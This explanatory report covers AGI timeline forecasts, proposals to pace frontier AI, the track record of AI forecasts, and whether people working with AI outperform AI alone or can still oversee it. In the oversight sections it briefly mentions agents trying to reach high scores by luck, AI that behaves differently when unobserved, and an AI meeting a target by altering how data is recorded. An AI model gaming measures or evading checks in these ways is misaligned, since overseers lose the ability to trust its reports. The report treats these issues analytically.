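On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. No incident had prompted the delay.

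A six-week delay to one training run hardly changes the date of AGI, because the company's research continues with the models it already has. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, but thinks this is slightly too low. Six weeks is still a long time between competitors who, by Amodei's account, are rarely more than a few months apart.

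Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve later ones. A regulator could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on artificial superintelligence (ASI). A wait after every new model can delay ASI by more than the length of one wait, because each late model also holds up the next. But the delay is limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

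*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes requiring AI companies to move most of the computing power they now spend on making AI more capable to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
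| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks for SAR, 4 weeks for TED-AI and 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | 126 days for superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months for SAR and 3.5 to 5 months for TED-AI |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year for the "intelligence explosion", the period when AI rapidly improves itself |

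These estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so an error in how the model represents AI research could affect several of them. They also assume very fast progress. If AGI is twenty years away for other reasons, a two-month wait after each new AI model might have quite different effects.

Critics want a much larger slowdown than Amodei has offered. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) likens the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks that making AI safe will take many years of slowdown, and that this probably requires an agreement with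 China.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which is law yet. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A rule about release alone would do little to delay SAR, because a company could keep using an unreleased model for its own research. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, could delay SAR more directly, because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in mid-2028, later than the AI Futures Project expects SAR to arrive.

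Forecasters at the Swift Centre, commissioned by Macroscopic Ventures, gave a 19% chance that a deliberate slowdown, voluntary or compulsory, would delay TED-AI by at least a year (Oscar, *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*). When Oscar added their forecasts to the AI Futures Project's dates, which assume no slowdown, the median for TED-AI moved seven to nine months later. The calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whenever AGI is due, but governments may be more likely to act if they have more time or if AI frightens them.

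### Which reasons has 2026 weakened?

The year's results count most heavily against the view that AI can't handle unfamiliar problems. A model that masters new environments using its own notes, and contributes to proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for generations, can evidently do more than repeat its training data. Unreliability on simple questions is also a weaker reason to expect AGI later than it was, because consistency scores rose sharply from one release to the next. Perception has improved less evenly, but it matters little for research done in text and code.

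The argument that AGI requires ideas we don't yet have has weakened somewhat in mathematics and very little elsewhere. AI still does poorly when it has to choose a worthwhile question and no computer can check the answer. Nothing in 2026 has shown that AI can pick up a workplace's unwritten knowledge over months. The limits on money and chips remain, although they will matter less if AGI arrives before they slow progress. Slow adoption is still a good reason to expect the economic effects to come late.

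A deliberate slowdown has become more plausible now that the head of a leading AI company is asking for one and Congress has bills to consider. But the measures Anthropic has adopted would delay AGI by a few weeks at most.

The reasons that remain strong apply mainly to AI that can do whole jobs in ordinary workplaces, and less to AI that can do AI research. A funder could expect SAR before 2030 and still expect AI to take many more years to replace doctors or civil servants. The AI Futures Project disagrees because it expects SAR to take only months to find whatever is missing. That is plausible if the missing piece is an idea that needs only thought and a few experiments. But if AI has to learn from long experience inside hospitals and government offices, faster research will shorten the wait much less.

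## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists both, along with the roboticist Hans Moravec's predicted date of around 2010.

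Until AGI arrives, the only predicted dates that can be shown wrong are those that were too early. These failures, which people often cite as a reason to distrust early dates, are therefore a biased sample. If AGI arrives in 2030, someone who predicted in 1970 that it would arrive in 2100 will have been much further off than Moravec. A fairer test uses questions on which forecasts could have proved either too high or too low, and on recent questions of that kind, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI.

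### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making predictions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, finishing a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the first 38 questions to be settled. Four of the outcomes concerned AI, and both groups had thought all four unlikely.

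| What AI achieved | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

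The last column shows how strongly each result favours the experts. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally should trust the experts 3.7 times as much after seeing only the Olympiad result. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65, but that assumes the results were independent. They were not, because better language models led to all of them. Treating them as a single surprise of average size gives a ratio of about 3.

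The experts' advantage didn't extend beyond AI, and over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were far too optimistic about climate technology. For example, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, but the median expert had expected 0.60 million and the median superforecaster 0.32 million. So the forecasters were not pessimistic about new technology in general.

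Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it didn't beat the formula either. The test somewhat favoured the formula, since many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly.

### Eighteen months of underestimates

Forecasters kept making the same error after the tournament. Ajeya Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2023 that language models had surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, and urged them to record their forecasts for the next two years. In October 2026 Todd reviewed the forecasts that he and others had made in the previous 18 months. The table combines his results with those of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

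| Question | Whose forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | LEAP experts | 14% | At least 33%, soon after the survey |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
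| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment so far | Most forecasters | Small | Small |

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check. Todd made his forecast in August 2025, when he expected faster progress than most of the panel. His forecast was 62 percentage points too low, but the error was smaller when measured in time. AI passed 32% about a year before he expected, and was close to 97%, his figure for 2030, more than three years early. Benchmark scores tend to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so a small error in timing can produce a large one in the score.

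The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that the median expert, surveyed in late 2025, did not expect AI to score 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, until the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score almost immediately. A reader commented that the hard set used as the baseline had only 15 problems, and that earlier models had together solved three, while GPT-5.2 solved five. The result is still far ahead of the forecast, but solving two more problems does not amount to five years of progress in any ordinary sense. Todd gives an even higher score, 53% by the end of 2025, perhaps for a different set of problems.

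The time-horizon forecast became outdated even faster. When LEAP's spring 2026 survey opened, the best published figure was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd predicted 6 hours by the end of the year and thinks that is on track. If the unofficial September estimate of 26.7 hours is even roughly right, his prediction was also much too low.

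The 2054 date comes from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, which gave as an example the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics problems with a million-dollar prize for each. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years. Other groups had expected AI to solve such a problem before 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median of 17 forecasters was December 2035, but that question requires AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Todd gave only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between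 solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new.

AI became much more capable than most people expected, and customers paid more for it than expected, but the wider economy changed about as little as most people had predicted (last two rows of the table).

### How did people who expected fast progress do?

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of very fast AI progress. They chose 2027 because it was their most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later, so they thought AGI was more likely to arrive after 2027 than by then.

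Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025 by dividing the actual pace of each measure by the predicted pace, and the results varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of their intended forecast, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

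Their overall figure of about 65%, later raised to about 75%, depends on the averaging method. Counting every prediction separately, instead of grouping them into categories, gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84% for the same period. Todd puts the pace at 70% to 90%, citing the AI Futures Project's August update. At 75%, an event the scenario predicted for April 2027, two years after its publication, would happen in December 2027. The prediction would be too early, but the error is small compared with the underestimates in mathematics. Lifland and colleagues calculated in November that progress on one measure, how much AI speeds up AI research, had moved five months ahead of the scenario.

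People who follow AI closely also predicted benchmark results well in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Its 421 respondents, recruited mostly through X and a newsletter, forecast AI's results for 2025. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the actual result was 40.7%. Respondents' forecasts were 7 points too high for SWE-bench Verified and 20 points too low for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Their worst miss was again revenue, which they put at $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined, when the actual total was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

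Half of these respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Those who expected HLMI later predicted the benchmarks slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. If accuracy on benchmarks were a good guide to accuracy about AGI, one group should have been clearly more accurate.

According to Epoch AI, people who agree about future benchmark scores can still disagree about AGI timelines because they interpret the scores differently. Eli Lifland expected AGI in the early 2030s, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that it is several decades away. They differ less about how fast scores will rise than about how well a high score reflects an AI's ability to do a job.

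### Do low benchmark forecasts mean that AGI dates are too late?

LEAP's experts underestimated programming scores and time horizons, so their median date for AGI, 2050, may also be too late. Todd describes a mistake that could affect both kinds of forecast. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often assumed a rate halfway between the old and the new, but the new rate continued. If LEAP's experts did the same when they thought about AGI, their dates are too late. Doubling the pace would cut the wait from 24 years to 12, moving the median date from 2050 to 2038.

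Past revisions also suggest that AI researchers react too slowly. Forecasters who have taken account of all the evidence shouldn't be able to guess which way their next revision will go. But the researchers' forecasts for HLMI shifted to earlier dates in 2022, in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, and probably again in 2024. This evidence is limited, because there were only three revisions and different people answered each time. The AI Futures Project does better on this test. In January 2026 it moved its dates later, and in the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues it moved them earlier.

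Moving the forecast from 2050 to 2038 assumes, however, that benchmarks measure everything AI still lacks. A forecaster might instead expect four more years of progress that benchmarks capture, followed by 20 years in which AI learns to do untidy jobs in real workplaces. If the first stage goes twice as fast, AGI arrives two years earlier, in 2048.

The events of 2025 fit this second picture better. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, people in the industry had hoped that training models on mathematics and coding would also make them much better at work that is hard to check. When that didn't happen, many of them moved their AGI dates later, even though test scores kept rising. Revenue is some evidence against this picture, because customers pay for usefulness rather than test scores. But a product can be worth billions to programmers and still be far from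 replacing workers in other professions.

No current forecast of AGI's arrival date has been scored yet. In the 2022 tournament, participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put it at 1% and AI experts at 9%, though Hadshar, who wrote up the AGI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, notes that only five AI experts answered. The tournament's accuracy results give little help in choosing between these estimates, because the institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their views on long-term risks. That finding concerns risks rather than dates, but no closer test exists.

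The long-range forecasts also change with the wording of the question. The superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as AI that could fully substitute for human labour or transform the world as deeply as that would. The second definition is stricter, but a lower probability over twenty more years suggests that these numbers are too rough to correct precisely.

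Company leaders have been wrong in the opposite direction about general ability. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. On 31 August 2026 he predicted that it would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) treats this as the old forecast with a new date. If so, the predicted wait, counted from April 2024, has grown from about 20 months to at least 44.

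AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) judges four of five settled forecasts to be wrong. The misses are Musk's first prediction, Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The one correct forecast was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The 20% success rate means little because the sample is tiny and the site picks the most publicised predictions. Still, the correct forecast was about a test with clear answers, and all the misses were about jobs or general ability.

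The benchmark record is therefore a good reason to expect earlier dates for milestones that depend mostly on coding and mathematics, such as an AI that can replace a company's programmers. It is a weaker reason to expect an earlier date for AI that can do nearly every job.

### How much weight should each group get?

A funder can use the record roughly as follows.

- **For AI's ability at checkable tasks over the next year or two,** start by extending the trend. Where forecasters disagree with it, give AI experts about three times the weight of superforecasters.
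- **For changes in jobs and the wider economy,** give the two groups equal weight, and don't assume that a jump in benchmark scores will show up there soon.
- **For company leaders,** multiply the wait by anything from one to three. Todd found that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18. Applied to Demis Hassabis's forecast of two to three years, made in October 2026, this gives late 2028 to late 2035.

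AGI depends on both abilities and jobs, so the right weights lie somewhere between the first two rules. The choice of weights has a modest effect on the combined forecast. The chance of AGI before 2032 implied by LEAP's experts is 5%. The AI Futures Project's is at least 35%, a minimum because the figure covers only the period before 2028. The two groups also define AGI differently. Using 35% for the AI Futures Project, equal weights give 20%. Someone who thought the record favoured the AI Futures Project by three to one would get about 28%.

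The three-to-one ratio comes from four related results in one tournament, and another burst of surprises could change it. Todd's rule for leaders comes mainly from short forecasts, and nobody knows whether it holds for forecasts of three years or more. Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Todd says he had corrected his main ones by the end of 2025, so moving his newer forecasts earlier to allow for them would correct them twice.

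## Do people working with AI do better than AI alone?

The case for human-in-the-loop systems depends partly on people adding something AI lacks. Dellermann and colleagues wrote in 2019 that people and AI would most likely share work for decades, because AGI was far off and each had strengths the other lacked. AI has since become much better at many of the things people were supposed to contribute.

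A person and an AI are complementary on a task if the pair does better than either does alone. Beating the AI is usually harder than beating the person. If people do better with an AI tool than without it, they have a good reason to use it. But that isn't a reason to keep the person on the task, because the AI might do even better alone.

### How a person can make the AI's answers worse

Suppose an AI judges whether each of 100 scans shows a tumour and gets 90 right. A doctor then overrules it on 20 of them. If the doctor can't tell when the AI is wrong, about 2 of those changes will correct a mistake and about 18 will replace a right answer with a wrong one. Together they would get about 90 + 2 − 18 = 74 scans right. If the doctor instead overruled the AI on only 6 scans, 5 of which it had misread, they would get 90 + 5 − 1 = 94 right.

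When a question has two possible answers, a person who overrules the AI improves the results only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases they overrule. If the AI errs 10% of the time, the person has to find cases where it errs more than five times as often as usual, and if it errs 1% of the time, more than fifty times as often. A person whose skill stays the same will therefore find it harder to add anything as the AI improves.

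Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment in which adding people to an AI improved accuracy on one task and reduced it on another. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

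### What hundreds of experiments found

The same paper combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, a scale on which 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
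| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The same, in creative tasks | +0.19 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but the pair usually did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The pair did beat the better of the two in creative tasks, though this gain comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance. It still differs clearly from the loss in decision tasks. The difference may arise because creative work is easier to share. For example, a person can choose the idea for a picture and the AI can fill in the details. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each worked out a complete answer, and the person then chose between them. Only three of the experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the job in advance.

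Most of these experiments used older AI that classified things or made predictions, not today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI pairs scored 0.53 above people alone and 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. This second gap looks larger than in the 2024 analysis, but the margins of error overlap.

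AI agents found the newer papers and extracted their numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested AI alone, so most of this research doesn't address complementarity. Both analyses are slightly biased against human-AI pairs because they compare each pair with whichever scored higher alone in that experiment, the people or the AI, and that higher score is partly due to luck.

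Pairs did better in the 2026 analysis when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. That could be because dividing the work helps, or because the tasks researchers choose to divide already suit collaboration. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

### Doctors and programmers

In two trials, doctors using GPT-4 similarly did no better than GPT-4 alone. In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues randomly gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 while they diagnosed written cases. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In a 2025 trial of treatment decisions with 92 doctors, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, but about the same as GPT-4 alone.

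Dividing the work between software and radiologists gave better results than radiologists alone in Sweden's MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, which Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025. The trial split nearly 106,000 women into two halves. In one, two radiologists read every scan, as usual. In the other, software rated each scan's risk, and two radiologists read only the riskiest scans while one read the rest. Radiologists using the software found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the usual group, and did 44% fewer readings. The trial didn't test software alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists were still necessary.

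In programming, even AI's benefit to people has been hard to measure. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

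METR (2026) published a follow-up in February with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both margins of error include no effect. METR considers the figures very weak evidence because some developers declined to take part rather than do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the data and estimates a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

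Workers report much larger gains. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff reported the smallest increase in value, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

Checking AI's output may use up part of the gain. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data from the software company Faros on 22,000 developers. Their individual output had risen, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster.

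None of these programming studies compares people working with AI to AI alone. The best evidence on that question comes from Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues, who left AI agents to do whole research projects and found that the agents showed poor judgement. People still add a good deal to long, untidy projects of this kind.

### Twenty years of chess

In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year, Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a chess program. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had recently beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. The programs prevented the tactical mistakes that usually separated the two players.

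In 2005, an online chess tournament allowed any combination of players and programs. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won it, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. They were good at deciding which positions to examine more deeply and what to do when their programs disagreed. Garry Kasparov concluded that a weak player who used the machine well could beat a strong player who used it less well.

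At that time, programs calculated far better than people but misjudged some long-term plans, and a person who knew these weaknesses could correct them. As the programs improved, the weaknesses became rarer and harder for people to recognise. The teams' advantage had probably disappeared by the late 2010s, though no single match marks its end. In the world championship of correspondence chess, where players may use programs and take days over a move, nearly every game is now a draw.

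People working with chess programs did better than the programs alone for ten to twenty years after programs caught up with the best players. Chess may be a poor guide to other work, though. Its rules never change and every program has the full position, whereas a doctor or an engineer often has information that the AI lacks.

### Forecasting as the current test

Forecasting is closer to that kind of work, because a forecaster has to decide which facts matter. It is also easy to score, since everyone's predictions can be checked against the same events.

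Both people and AIs can enter the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest of about fifty questions. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI came third, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In September, an AI won for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). With so few questions, though, luck has a large effect on who wins.

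A stricter comparison is between teams of the ten best bots and ten professional forecasters. For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' answers. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in the summer, a gap that chance could easily produce. They had led by 1.25 points in the spring and by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In the individual rankings, people took the top four places in the summer but only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

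Another comparison suggests the same thing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with superforecasters on a large set of questions, but its human forecasts date from 2024 and it has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection to the old human baseline is reasonable.

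People and bots with equal scores could still do better together, because they may be wrong about different things. In the spring comparison, Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, while many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots did better on numerical questions and worse on yes-or-no ones, though only 21 questions were numerical.

Whether combining two forecasts helps depends on how similar their errors are. Suppose an AI's forecasts of inflation typically miss by 1 percentage point and a person's by 1.2. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the two forecasts typically misses by about 0.8, better than either alone. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the average misses by about 1.1, worse than the AI alone. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) likewise notes that when AI models are combined,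 a weaker forecaster with independent errors can add more than a stronger one that repeats the others' forecasts.

People who consult AI give up some of this independence. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that top forecasters already use AI to find information and add to their own analysis. The professionals in Metaculus' comparison may therefore have been people with AI, competing against AI without people. If so, their small lead suggests that the people were adding very little on average. (de Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting AI.)

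### Do mixed forecasting teams beat both?

Three studies looked at people and AI forecasting together. In *AI-augmented predictions*, 991 people answered six forecasting questions and could consult an AI assistant. Their accuracy was 24% to 28% higher than the control group's. Even an assistant instructed to be overconfident helped. The comparison with the control group shows that AI helped people, but not whether people with AI did better than AI alone.

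Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked AI models, 346 managers and three investors which of 30 new ventures on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. The best model put 79% of pairs of ventures in the right order, and the best human forecaster managed about 60%. Combining human and AI forecasts didn't beat the best model. However, the researchers combined the forecasts after they were made, so nobody could question the AI or give it information it lacked.

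Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, let people work with the AI. Participants forecast questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and Ming scored their forecasts on a scale where 0 is perfect and answering 50% every time scores 25. Ming later sorted the people who had AI by how they had used it.

| Forecasters | Number | Average error |
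|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| The four AI models alone | 4 | 5.5 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used AI to confirm a guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who argued back and forth with AI | 9 | 3.8 |

The nine people in the last row beat every model, the best of which scored 4.6. But across all 42 people with AI, the average error was about 13.6, hardly better than without AI and far worse than the models alone. Those who used the AI to confirm a guess would have done better by answering 50% to every question.

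This was a small pilot, and Ming didn't assign people to different ways of working with the AI. The nine successful forecasters also scored higher on tests of curiosity, intellectual humility and reasoning, so teaching others to argue with the AI might not produce the same result. The study didn't control when people made their forecasts relative to movements in the market, whose own error was 3.5. Ming is preparing a larger study. For now, the evidence suggests that only a minority of people can improve on a good forecasting AI.

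People may contribute more on less familiar kinds of question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but sees an open problem in conditional forecasts, such as how much a particular election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

### Can people check work they can't follow?

A person who doesn't improve the AI's average accuracy may still catch rare, serious mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people are losing this ability too, partly because they use AI so much.

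A coding agent produces plans, reasoning, tool calls and code faster than anyone can read them, and it keeps asking for permission to continue. After enough harmless requests, people approve new ones without looking (approval fatigue). They also tend to accept automated suggestions that are wrong (automation bias). Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers took shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, or assuming that code was correct because it had passed its tests.

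Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 5 are harmful. A reviewer stops 3 of the harmful actions but also mistakenly stops 2% of the harmless ones. That makes about 23 interruptions, only 3 of them necessary. If a better agent takes only one harmful action in 1,000, the same reviewer still makes about 20 needless interruptions per 1,000 actions, but catches a harmful action only about once every 1,700 actions. The review may still be worthwhile if the harmful action would have deleted a hospital's records, but it is hard to stay alert for something so rare.

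The reviewer's skills may also fade. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people to handle the hardest situations while taking away the routine work that kept them in practice. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found signs of this in four Polish clinics that had introduced AI for colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the drop.

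*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that draws on many such studies but doesn't measure how many errors a typical reviewer misses. Its proposals include making people pause at important decisions, rotating reviewers before they tire, and giving them enough practice to keep their skills. It also warns that people agree with AI more readily if they see its answer before forming their own. But forming an answer first isn't enough, because the worst forecasters in Ming's pilot had a guess and wanted the AI to confirm it.

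People can sometimes check an AI's work without following how it was done, if they have evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the AI's answer. A computer can verify a formal proof that no mathematician has read, provided someone has checked that the theorem is stated as intended. A business can compare an AI's sales forecasts with later sales. Epoch AI's researchers could confirm from their agents' working notes that the agents had been trying repeatedly to get a high score by luck.

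Checking a few decisions thoroughly can also work better than glancing at all of them. If a reviewer examines 50 decisions chosen at random and finds no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 6%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the reviewer would have to examine about 3,000 and find no mistakes. Random checks are therefore better at detecting common errors than at ruling out rare disasters. They also work only if the reviewer can recognise a mistake and the AI behaves the same way when nobody is checking.

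### Skill, checking and authority over aims

How long people remain useful depends on what they contribute. Skill is the easiest contribution to lose, because it helps only while people know or notice things the AI doesn't. In forecasting, the professionals' lead shrank from 20 points to almost nothing within a year. Skill should stay useful longer in jobs that depend on a workplace's unwritten knowledge or on deciding which research is worth doing.

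People can still check AI's work after it becomes better than them at a task, since it is often easier to recognise a good result than to produce one. A patient can tell whether the pain has gone without knowing any medicine. But when results take years to appear, or only an expert could spot a mistake, checking will become difficult soon after AI overtakes the experts. Better tools, including other AI systems that look for errors, could delay that, though people would need a reason to trust those systems.

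People don't have to be better than AI at anything to have authority over its aims, which means deciding what it should try to achieve. One patient may prefer a longer life and another a less painful one, and neither is making a mistake that a more accurate system could correct. An AI might predict a patient's choice very well, but most people would still want to choose for themselves. The same applies to the aims of a city's transport system, which many people have to settle together.

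This kind of authority could outlast AGI, but it is of little use unless people can tell whether the AI is doing what they asked. A city council that tells an AI to reduce traffic injuries needs to know whether the AI made the roads safer or changed how the police record accidents.

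## What can groups of people achieve with the help of AI?

A city's residents want different things from it, so no single expert can settle its aims for them. Groups can also help with questions that have a right answer, because they are sometimes more accurate than their best member. AI may help with both kinds of question, but a tool that helps people agree doesn't necessarily help them find the right answer, and the best-known experiments mostly measured either agreement or accuracy.

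### Why a group can beat its best member

Suppose five engineers estimate the cost of repairing a bridge, and the true cost turns out to be $10 million. They estimate $7, $8, $11, $12 and $13 million. On average, each engineer is off by $2.2 million, and the best is off by $1 million. But the average of the five estimates is $10.2 million, which is off by only $0.2 million, because the low estimates nearly cancel the high ones.

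The errors cancel only if they point in different directions. If *n* people make equally large errors on average, and any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*, then

typical error of the average ÷ typical error of one person = √(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × *r*)

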